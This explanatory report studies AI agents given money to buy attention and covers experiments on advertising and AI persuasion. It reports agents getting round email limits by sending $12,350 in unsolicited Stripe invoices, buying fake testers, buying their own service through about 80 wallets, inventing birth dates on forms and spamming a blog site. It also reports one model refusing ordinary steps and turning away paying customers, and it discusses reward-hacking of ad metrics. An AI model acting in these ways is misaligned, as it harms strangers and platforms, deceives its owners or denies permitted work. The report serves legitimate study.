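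Lobsty's anonymous owners told Wilkins that the agent runs on Claude Sonnet, draws on the work of stand-up comedians and came up with the idea itself. In March 2026 Lobsty picked Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, who describes himself as a "PR expert", from about 70 candidates on RentAHuman. The owners said the agent made almost all the decisions and they stepped in only to make sure the lobster would be looked after.

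But Lobsty's owners also did part of the checking. The agent couldn't see photos or video, so they told it that the footage didn't show the moment of release, and it then complained to Alvarez in public. It is unclear whether Lobsty ever paid him. Lobsty wrote that the $270 had left escrow, while Alvarez wrote that he had worked for two days without being paid. The owners said they thought the payment had gone through and blamed the site for any problem. Most of the posts got only a few likes, so the agent may have bought very little attention.

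Several people said publicly that another agent, Memeothy, had hired them through RentAHuman, but it is disputed whether the hiring happened as they described. Memeothy was already known for supposedly founding a religion on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Eva Wolfangel interviewed three of these people for the German newspaper Die Zeit. All three had contacted Memeothy themselves, and their dealings took place in private messages on X, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, it got a reply after more than a week, suggesting that they move to X because of "technical problems".

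This undermines the story that an agent went looking for people and hired them through the marketplace, but it is weaker evidence that no agent was involved. Applicants normally make the first contact when someone advertises a job, as Rogers did with the flowers. A slow reply could come from a person, or from an agent that its owner rarely switches on. The account doesn't settle the important question of who decided to deal with these three people.

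Artificial Studio, which sells AI image and video tools, goes further and concludes that none of the RentAHuman story was true. Its main evidence is data that the researcher Christopher Helm downloaded in February from the site's unprotected database. More than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile had zero bookings. The duplicates are a good reason to distrust the site's current figure of more than 787,000 profiles. The lack of bookings is harder to interpret. The site handles direct bookings separately from advertised jobs, so the bookings column may not have counted people who got work by applying. Still, the lack of bookings is consistent with Mehta and Deshkumar's finding that 35 of the 37 jobs marked "completed" had no worker assigned.

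The company's own numbers don't show that agents are hiring people. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a page from the start-up's investor, reports 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Some users were paying $10 a month for verification, hoping that more agents would see their profiles. Two thousand such subscriptions would account for all of that revenue, even if no agent had hired anyone.

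To find out whether an agent made a decision, an investigator would ideally start with its instructions and its trace, the stored record of its reasoning, tool calls and messages. The instructions show whether the owner asked for publicity. The trace shows where the idea first came up and whether the owner suggested it, picked it from a list or only heard about it later. It also helps to know who could approve the payment, because if the owner had to click "yes", the owner made the purchase on the agent's proposal. Running the agent again with the same instructions would show whether it tends to come up with such ideas or whether the owner published one good result out of many.

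Outsiders rarely get any of this, but they can ask the worker which party wrote first, look for a payment record and check whether the agent knew things it couldn't have found out, as with Lobsty and the video. An agent's words are poor evidence. An account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar think the technical detail and rapid posting point to an AI author, but an owner can easily ask an AI to write such a post.

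A decision an agent makes on its own may still be what its owner wanted. Lobsty's owners built a comedian and gave it money, so they should have expected something like the silly stunt with a lobster. Mehta and Deshkumar go too far when they list agents with misaligned goals as "partially observed" on the site. Their examples are a coding assistant that posted software jobs and an agent named Clawdia that arranged a delivery in Barcelona. Both may have acted without a person approving each step, but there is no sign that either owner objected.

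### Influencer software and invented influencers

Companies that use influencers for ordinary marketing have no reason to claim that an AI had the idea. Products such as Influur's Pulse 2.0 let record labels automate the same steps that RentAHuman's customers go through. Even if the software picks the creators, it is an agent told to advertise, because the label asked for the campaign. The main difference from a job board such as RentAHuman, where people mostly offer their time, is that the software approaches people who already have an audience.

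Paid promotion gets harder to check as the number of influencers grows. An employee who hires five influencers to promote a song can watch all their videos. Software that hires five hundred can confirm that each video exists and mentions the song, but it may miss that a creator is mocking it.

Human promoters can also refuse. Rogers stopped answering when he learned what the flowers were for, and then told WIRED's readers about it. The software that sells ad space at auction has no reputation to protect and can't tell a newspaper about a campaign. People's ability to refuse and speak out is therefore a safeguard against covert campaigns, but a limited one. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only their own task, so someone paid $1 to follow an account may not know what the other 499 followers are for.

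AI-generated influencers remove that safeguard. They are invented people whose faces, voices and posts all come from software. An agent with the right tools could run one without recruiting anybody, so nobody would be there to ask who the client is, demand more money or talk to a reporter. Followers would see a recommendation from an invented person who has never used the product.

But an invented influencer starts without followers, so the agent would have to build an audience slowly or buy one through ads. If it buys ads, it again has to deal with a platform's checks.

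## What agents did when given real money and a broad goal

An agent with a broad goal has to decide whether attention is worth buying, then find someone willing to sell it. Bottleneck Labs left that decision to agents in July and August 2026, as did Andon Labs at the start of December. None of the 23 businesses in these tests made a profit.

### One app, $350 and 24 hours

The July agent, which Bottleneck Labs named Saul, ran on GPT 5.6 Sol. It had a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address, $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual card, and control of GutCheck, an app already on sale. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

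Saul first checked the cash, users and subscriptions, found parts of the app that needed work and made several useful changes to the code. It then reasoned that growth was a better use of its time than engineering, and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. After bot checks and sign-in errors kept it out of the forums and ad platforms, it opened an account with TestFi, the user-testing service, and ordered the fifty testers.

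Saul also struggled to pay TestFi. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested it properly. Saul's login for its other card had expired, and when it logged in again it used the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It tried a transfer through the payment company Stripe but had no login for the underlying bank. It then emailed TestFi to ask how to pay by bank transfer.

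Saul could also be considerate. It asked Jeffrey Roberts for permission to promote the app on his forum for patients, and he agreed. Saul asked Roberts to post for it only after another bot check stopped it from posting itself. Within the same 24 hours, Saul also sent mass emails and bought testers.

In the last 12 hours of its 24-hour run, Saul changed the app's price six times, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. Bottleneck Labs writes that the agent "panicked", but ordinary calculation would also explain the cuts. Any income the app lost after the run didn't count. Making the app free could also add users while giving up revenue, and the prompt didn't specify which kind of growth mattered.

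If all five new users were paid testers, the $99.50 works out to $19.90 each, but some may have come because of the emails, the free price or Roberts's post. The write-up's title gives the loss as $447, most of which was presumably the cost of running the model.

This was one run with one app, and the agent lost three hours of it when Chrome used up the Mac's memory. The broken card system was the lab's mistake. The run shows that GPT 5.6 Sol can buy fake growth when other methods fail, but not how often it would.

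### Seven agents told to make money

In August, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours. Each agent had a Mac mini, a bank account, an email address, a Stripe account for taking payments, and browsing tools designed to get past the puzzles websites use to block bots. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents had no existing business, so they had to invent one.

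The agents spent about $360 of their original $2,100, ending with $1,740.20. Running the models cost about $2,800 more, so limits on the agents' bank accounts would have applied to only about a ninth of the experiment's total cost. The agents' only income was $5 that one of them paid itself.

That agent, which ran on Grok 4.5, decided to sell rewritten résumés because "people pay for that pain point immediately". It turned to email without trying any other marketing, and collected about 780 addresses, 373 of them from one Hacker News hiring thread. One job seeker reported getting about three emails a day.

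The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had a better product. It checked people's public code for problems, sent them a free report and offered a deeper audit for a fee. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, the agent bought a subscription to a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that provider blocked it.

Then the agent began sending invoices through Stripe, which emails them to customers on the seller's behalf. This let it reach people without an email account of its own. In its reasoning, it called this "a delivery mechanism I fully control". It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to strangers who had ordered nothing. After hitting its own email limit, the Grok agent found the same method and sent invoices for another $81.

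The Qwen agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report. Recipients complained, and Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices. The totals would probably have been higher if it had not stepped in.

GPT 5.6 Sol, again named Saul, offered to fix a company's landing page (the page people reach when they click an ad) within 48 hours. It sent only 20 messages, and when nobody replied, it began posting publicly about its work and paying for exposure. Together, the seven agents got only 76 ad showings and no customers.

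The other agents get less attention because they did less. Almost all seven chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one, running on a model called Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The invoices came from only two agents, so the headline numbers don't reflect how the group as a whole behaved. Bottleneck Labs has published the full traces, including the agents' messages and tool calls, so other researchers can check its interpretation.

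### Fifteen businesses that could buy ads

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) is the largest of these tests and the only one in which ads clearly brought in customers. On November 30, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, with the goal of making the most profit.

According to Faisal, each business had a bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, and could start more agents to help. Besides the ban on cold outreach, the rules required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that two of the models passed some tasks to a person, so the businesses may have been a little less independent than the rules required.

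Andon Labs lists the revenue and losses of all 15 businesses. Adding the two gives a rough estimate of what each model spent. Faisal gives advertising costs only for Astra, so for the other two models this estimate is an upper limit on ad spending.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Average total spending | Average spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $65 |
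| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $342 | At most $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $282 | At most $282 |

Fable's ads cost too much for what they sold. Its 11 sales brought in $697.91, or about $63.45 each, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something. Even if the products had cost nothing to make and deliver, the break-even cost per click would have been 1.7% of $63.45, or about $1.08.

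Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks. Fable's businesses spent about $1,711 in total. If their costs apart from ads were as low as Astra's, around $24 per business, each click cost roughly $2.50, more than twice what it was worth to Fable.

Faisal puts the typical conversion rate for campaigns run by people at about 4%. At that rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640, and Fable's five businesses together would have lost about $70 instead of $1,013. The comparison is a bit unfair in both directions. A shop that opened on Monday and has no reviews would probably convert fewer visitors than an established one, whoever runs it. On the other hand, some of the products cost money to deliver.

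The averages also hide big differences between Fable's businesses:

- Rescheck Desk sold four energy-code reports to builders for $316 in total. It spent about $112 for each sale of $79.
- Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales for $338 but spent about $420 per sale.
- Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow made five sales between them for about $44. At a conversion rate of 1.7%, a sale of under $9 justifies paying only about 15 cents per click.
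- Tacky & Bright sold nothing and lost $95.

Rescheck Desk had the most promising figures, because it would have covered its costs at a price of about $115 if the same four builders had still bought. Four sales are far too few to tell whether they would have bought at that price.

### Why the model that spent least came first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. Since every business lost money, the easiest way to rank well was to spend little. A model that spent none of its $5,000 would have ranked above all three.

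Faisal reports that Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item on the benchmark, adds that Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra guessed right for these 77 hours, but it couldn't have known that because it had no sales from which to learn a conversion rate.

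Astra also didn't follow the strategy consistently. One of its businesses, Gathered Portrait, lost $254, more than the other four combined. Some of its low spending also seems to have come from trouble getting things done. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, filed 21 requests for human help, and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally.

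The run's short length also favoured caution. Fable's spending revealed, for example, that builders will pay $79 for an energy-code report. An owner could use that information for months, but the benchmark score didn't include it. Astra ranked higher, but many owners would still rather have Fable's results.

OpenAI's models did better in a simulation by the same company. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run an imaginary vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, leads with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. People already walk past a vending machine, whereas a new website has to find or buy its visitors. The comparison is loose because the model versions also differ, but it suggests that a model can be good at running a business without being good at finding its first customers.

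MMM-Bench has other weaknesses. Each model had only five businesses, the weeks before Christmas are unusual for shopping, and the losses leave out the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' August test, that cost was much larger than the agents' own spending. Andon Labs also operates Pion, the platform for autonomous companies that the businesses ran on, so it has an interest in its conclusion that models are getting close to running a profitable business.

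### Ad budgets in a simulated market

Real tests are too small to show whether a model is good at deciding how much to spend on ads, but a simulation can repeat the same decisions many times. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run an imaginary wholesale shop with $80,000 for 30 simulated days, ten times per model. The agents bought stock, set prices, got permits, answered customers and chose ad budgets while competing with 60 scripted sellers. Product and supplier data came from the trading site Alibaba.com.

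The measure of advertising skill is profit after ad costs divided by ad costs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol tried three small campaigns, saw that all were losing money, stopped two and cut spending on the third to $2 a day. The third campaign then made $151.82 on about $17 of advertising, a return of about 9.

Sol had the highest average return over ten runs, at 9.0. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 6.9, Claude Fable 5 averaged 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.3. Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5 had negative returns, at −1.0 and −1.8. A return of −1 means the whole ad budget was wasted, and it can fall lower when the ads bring in sales that lose money. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 sold 98 of 142 orders for less than they cost to supply.

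Pan and colleagues contrast Sol's careful run with one in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 identified a campaign that was losing money but kept switching it off and on again. GLM-5.2's return in that run was −1.87, but its average over ten runs was 4.2, so the example makes it look worse than it was.

The researchers also wrote three fixed advertising policies and compared them. Running small tests added $21.45 of final wealth per dollar of advertising, while spending without looking at the results added $4.94. The researchers favour small tests on this measure, but the policy that ignored results spent almost six times as much, so by these figures it added about a third more wealth in total. An agent told to maximise profit should therefore prefer it to small tests.

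Ads in the Business Arena simulation return far more money than the ones Fable bought. Careless spending there made nearly $5 per dollar, while Fable, which advertised to real customers, lost money. High scores in the simulation may therefore be weak evidence that an agent could advertise profitably on Google.

Here too, an agent could do fairly well by doing nothing, although the designers charged the shop $200 a day to discourage this. An agent that never bought any stock would finish with $74,000, and six of the 15 models averaged less than that.

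In Business Arena, an agent sets an ad budget with a single command, without signing in to a platform. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they test what an agent chooses to do, not whether it could do it on a live site. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best advertising returns of any model in the simulation, but it couldn't place an ad at all in Bottleneck Labs' July test.

### Raising money through unpaid attention

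The AI Village, a project from AI Digest, gives some idea of what agents can do through unpaid attention. A group of agents, each with its own computer, works towards a shared goal while the public watches online. The agents raised money for charity in both 2025 and 2026, but did much worse the second time.

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the first campaign ran for 30 days, at about two hours a day, with four agents working at a time. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful promotion. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, held a public question-and-answer session and sent a press release.

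The agents hit the same kind of barriers as Saul. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a good record of comments on Reddit so it could later post about the fundraiser, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. The Claude models refused to tick boxes saying "I am not a robot".

In 2026, newer and more capable models raised $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders. Tekofsky attributes the drop from 2025 mainly to a loss of human interest (*More capable AI, less money raised*, 2026). Most of the 2025 donations came from people who were watching the agents and who could also join their chat to help them. In 2026 only agents could use the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

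So the attention that led to donations in 2025 went largely to the project, and the agents had not attracted it themselves. The agents in the business tests had no audience already watching them. The $1,984 raised in donations is therefore hard to compare with the $826 that 15 businesses earned through ads in MMM-Bench, because people who donate to an experiment they enjoy watching are very different from strangers who need a product such as a funeral programme.

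Without that crowd, the 2026 agents mostly promoted the fundraiser to other AIs. A Claude Opus agent joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. The comments probably raised little money.

The organisers also gave the agents a tool for requesting approval before they contacted people who hadn't asked to hear from them. A bug lost the first day's requests, and approvals were slow after that, according to AI Digest's summary, which was written by an AI model and carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. When people criticised the posts on agent platforms, the agents switched to making videos and games for humans. One supporter pointed out that a tool for generating thank-you letters was misleading, because the letters didn't come from the agents. The agents generally fixed such problems quickly. Nobody was following the business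 agents' work this closely and telling them when they had gone wrong.

### Do closed channels push agents towards worse methods?

In July, Saul tried ordinary ads first and turned to the testers after the ads failed. Bottleneck Labs says Saul bought fake growth because it couldn't buy ads or post on forums, which left it "with no other options on the table". But Saul could also have gone back to improving the app, or stopped and reported that it was stuck.

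*How my AI built its own business* describes SmithersBot, an agent that its developer, Overing, told to build a business. The post is Overing's account of his own software, which it also promotes. The agent built a service for other AI agents and chose its own measure of success, a place in the top 25 of x402scan, which ranks services that agents pay for. It listed the service in directories and built a landing page, but got no customers. It then created and funded about 80 cryptocurrency wallets and used each one to buy the service, which put the service in the top ten by number of users over 24 hours.

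But nothing had blocked SmithersBot. Its honest promotion reached the intended places and didn't work. Buying from itself was also cheap, since most of the money presumably came back. The table compares this case with the others.

| Agent | What went wrong | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol, July | It couldn't post on forums or place ads | Bought testers and emailed users |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, August | Nobody answered its 20 messages | Posted in public and paid for exposure |
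| Qwen 3.8 | It reached its email limit | Changed provider, then sent invoices |
| Grok 4.5 | It reached its email limit | Sent invoices |
| SmithersBot | It had no customers | Bought its own service |

Only the first agent turned to spam after it failed to buy ads, so the evidence for that shift is a single run. Grok's agent was already spamming people before anything stopped it, and it had not tried to advertise first. In August, GPT 5.6 Sol moved from email to paid exposure, which was an improvement if anything.

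The evidence is better for a broader pattern, in which agents looked for another way to get the same result when a method stopped working, and some gave little attention to why it had stopped. Email providers limit sending partly to prevent spam. The Qwen agent treated the limit as a delivery problem and called Stripe "a legitimate workaround", although an unwanted invoice is worse for the recipient than an unwanted email.

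Models respond to obstacles differently. In MMM-Bench, some sign-up forms asked for a date of birth. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused because it would be "a false statement about identity". When Astra met obstacles, it asked a person for help. Neon was the most independent of the three and Astra the least, so an owner who wants an agent that never gets stuck may be choosing one that lies on forms. But with only two false dates on record, this is a guess, not a measured difference.

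### The prompt, the deadline and the ban on outreach

In both prompts, Bottleneck Labs told its agents to get as much as possible immediately, without mentioning the people on the receiving end. The invoices made sense under a literal reading. The Qwen agent billed $12,350 and spent almost nothing sending the invoices, so collecting just 1% would have made it about $124. The harm fell on strangers, Stripe and the lab's reputation, none of which the prompt told the agent to consider.

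A better prompt might well have prevented this. But all seven agents received the same prompt, and only two sent invoices, while most of them slept. The prompt left room for bad behaviour, but what each agent did depended on its model.

The deadlines probably mattered too. A good reputation takes months to build, and ad platforms need time and sales to learn who responds to an ad, so neither is much use to an agent with one to three days. A bad reputation also takes time to do harm, so an agent that has used up its goodwill by the final hour has lost nothing that the test measures. Saul's price cuts fit this explanation well.

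The long sleeps in August don't fit the deadline explanation, since an agent short of time shouldn't spend 40 of its 72 hours doing nothing. Short deadlines also don't explain everything that looks like spam. The AI Village agents had much longer, and one of them still flooded a small website with comments. SmithersBot is meant to pursue goals over weeks, but it bought fake customers within days.

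Agents in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench had working ads, and neither Faisal nor 新智元 reports any spam there, even though every business had email. This may be because the rules banned cold outreach, because the agents could reach customers through Google, or because the models were newer and better behaved. MMM-Bench differed from Bottleneck Labs' tests in all three ways, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

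Because the ban stopped agents from writing to strangers, buying ads was the quickest way left to find customers in 77 hours. Fable's large ad bills therefore don't show that it prefers paid attention. It might have sent emails, as the agents in August did, if the rules had allowed it.

A cleaner experiment would give one model the same business and prompt in four versions, one for each combination of ads working or blocked and cold outreach allowed or banned. Each version would need several runs. Pan and colleagues found that about a third of the variation in final wealth came from differences between runs of the same model, even in an identical simulated market. The August test cost about $450 per agent, including the cost of running the models, so ten runs of each version would cost about $18,000.

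## What paid attention achieves and how optimising for it changes the message

Some people who see an ad would have bought the product anyway, so an agent that credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it will overestimate the ad's effect. Anyone who uses the same figures to judge how much influence the agent has gained will overestimate that too.

### How many sales an ad causes

Platforms usually report *attribution*, crediting an ad with a sale if the buyer saw or clicked the ad shortly before. A lift study instead compares people who could see the ad with a random *holdout group* who could not. *Lift* is the percentage by which the ad raised sales, or some other outcome, above the holdout group's level. If 100 people would have bought anyway and 105 do, the lift is 5%.

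Not every advertiser runs experiments, so analysts have tried to estimate lift without a holdout group. In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tested two such methods against 663 large randomised experiments on Facebook. Both methods compare people who saw an ad with people who did not. One uses machine learning to adjust for differences between the two groups, and the other matches people who had about the same chance of seeing the ad. The table gives the median lift.

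| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The 83% comes from a careful model, not from Facebook's own attribution. The model adjusted for more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than advertisers can normally get. Plain attribution makes no such adjustment, so it may well be further off, though Gordon and colleagues did not test it.

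The estimates are too high because platforms' ad auctions favour people who are likely to respond, so those who see an ad were often already more likely to buy. To correct for this, an analyst would need details of each auction that platforms typically don't keep.

Suppose an agent spends $500 on ads for an established shop that earns $30 on each sale. Of the people who see the ads, 105 buy something, and 100 of them would have bought anyway. The ads caused five sales at $100 each, so the shop loses $70 on each of them. If a model estimated the lift at 24%, the ads would appear to have caused about 20 sales at $25 each, for a profit of $5 per sale. Attribution based on every buyer who saw an ad would give 105 sales at less than $5 each. An agent using either figure would raise the budget.

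The agent would probably also shift money towards the audiences with the best figures. These tend to be people who already know the shop, and Gordon and colleagues found that their methods did worse on campaigns aimed at such people. The agent could report better results every week while bringing in fewer new customers, which would be a reward hack even if it did nothing underhand.

A new business has less of this problem, because hardly anyone would find its website without the ads. The measurement expert Karan Dhir suggests treating randomised lift as evidence and modelled lift as "telemetry", which helps with running a campaign but doesn't prove what the campaign caused (Rijo, 2026, *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x*). An agent could use modelled figures to notice a broken ad, but it would still need an experiment before multiplying the budget.

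Advertising can be profitable. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly withheld ads from a small share of the people targeted by over 200,000 American advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue on average, so an advertiser needed a margin of about 30% to break even. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the experiment was properly randomised.

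Experienced advertisers earned higher returns, but only if they kept updating their campaigns. A new agent has no experience advertising its product. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses in MMM-Bench took in about 41 cents for each dollar they spent on ads and other costs.

### Political ads in real elections

Political advertising is a better test of influence than shopping, and researchers who ran very large experiments on it mostly found effects close to zero.

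In 2020 the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Donald Trump in five battleground states. The people it targeted saw an average of 754 ads. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared their turnout with that of a randomly chosen control group. The ads had no detectable effect on turnout overall. They raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between these two effects is only just statistically significant, and the experiment could not measure whether anyone switched candidates.

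Another experiment removed political ads instead of adding them. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied about 63,000 users and removed all political ads from some people's feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. They report that the results rule out a turnout effect of more than 0.0069 percentage points, which is implausibly precise for a study of this size. The true bound is probably 0.69 points, since they seem to have measured turnout on a scale from 0 to 1.

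Only some of the ads that Allcott and colleagues removed were meant to change minds. Campaigns showed presidential ads mostly to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw were requests for donations, while 26% were meant to persuade. The study also covers only the last weeks of a race that was already widely discussed. Ads might have more effect for an unknown candidate or on an obscure local question.

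Ads with small effects can still be a cheap way to win votes. A Cato Institute research brief on the same experiment calculates that $1,000 of extra ads produced at most 30 net votes, or one for every $33. It estimates that television produces about 6 votes per $1,000, or one for every $167. The extra ads also brought in at most $2,208 in donations per $1,000, so a campaign might get its money back and buy more attention with it. However, the results are also consistent with the ads having no effect.

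Views and clicks are a poor guide to whether ads change what people do, so an agent that relies on them could easily report a campaign as a success when it had little or no effect. *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) found that a set of Democratic ads in Florida in 2018, seen more than 1.1 million times, had very small effects on the vote. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan et al., 2024) reports three British trials in which ads reached many people and got fairly high engagement but did not get more people to register.

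### Messages and conversations written by AI

Language models can write a different message for every reader, but there is only weak evidence so far that this makes ads work better. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI-written messages changed political attitudes, but messages tailored to the reader and live chats with the AI did little better than one generic message. Participants in most studies of AI persuasion are also paid to read or chat, so the results can't show whether AI-written ads would do better in a real feed, where people can scroll past.

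Argyle et al. used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer models are better at persuading people in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign ads. One topic was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, while an ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5.

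AI can now also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and human experts argue for policies in text chats. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

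The advantage seems to come from how much AI can write. It answered in less than a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

AI was also better than professional fundraisers at raising money. After a conversation, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

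Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. One chat could therefore be very useful to an agent seeking an immediate donation, but building lasting support would probably take repeated chats.

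### One open conversation against eight weeks of hints

People in those experiments had agreed to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday use of a chatbot. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for those eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

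The eight weeks of hints moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to tell apart from zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a slight effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had come across the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant. Even then, 40% never came across it. The hints were also weak, typically totalling 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 from the chatbot that argued openly. People whose chats offered more openings for the argument were no more persuaded.

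The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions right after it but often long after the last hint. Among people who had an opening for a hint in the last 24 hours, the hints' effect on the combined measure was about three times the average. That was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect, so timing explains only part of the difference.

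This is reassuring about a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, the threat Velez and colleagues had in mind. By contrast, an agent with an ad budget has no users whose conversations it could slip hints into, but it can pay for clicks and send people straight to a chatbot that argues openly. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Paid ads can help with this, since they only have to get people to start talking to the chatbot and don't have to change their minds.

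### What one changed view costs

For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68 on average, including about 5 cents of computing.

The cost of a changed view follows from a simple formula:

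cost per changed view = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people whose view changes

The share is a net figure, so people who move the other way count against it. The calculation by Chen and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

- Showing a video ad costs $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per person.
- In a survey experiment, either an ad or a chat changes the views of about 5% of people for at least a month.
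- Outside the survey, where people pay less attention, the ad keeps only 1% of that effect.
- The chat keeps all of its effect.

The ad alone costs $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01), or $100, per changed view. The ad that leads to a chat costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. The researchers lowered that to $53 by also paying people $1 to talk, and estimated $48 for people from a paid survey panel.

The chat's advantage depends on the last two assumptions. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect would remain outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chat's effect in the same way. If the chat keeps its full effect, the ad alone is cheaper once it keeps more than about 1.4% of its effect.

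| Share of the survey effect that survives | Ad alone | Ad that leads to a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ad 1%, chat 100% | $100 | $74 |
| Ad 3%, chat 100% | $33 | $74 |
| Ad 14%, chat 50% | $7 | $147 |

The $7 is probably too low. It would mean about 140 changed views per $1,000, while the maximum in the Cato Institute's brief is 30 net votes, though a vote for president is harder to change than an opinion about college fees. The $33 in the second row happens to match the brief's lowest cost per vote. It is therefore unclear whether ads or chats change views more cheaply. Newer models make it more likely that chats are cheaper. If their lead over ads in the 2026 comparison also lasted for a month, the $74 would fall to about $49.

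The chat has a larger effect on each person it reaches, but it reaches very few. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 votes. People who accept such an offer may also be unusually open to persuasion.

Nearly all of the $3.68 went on ads, so an agent trying to cut the cost of influence would gain most by making the ads more effective. If twice as many people started a chat for the same money, the cost per changed view would fall from $74 to about $37. This rewards whatever ad gets people to click, whether or not the ad is true.

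### Moloch's Bargain

An agent that keeps choosing the version of a message people like best may make the message less honest. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

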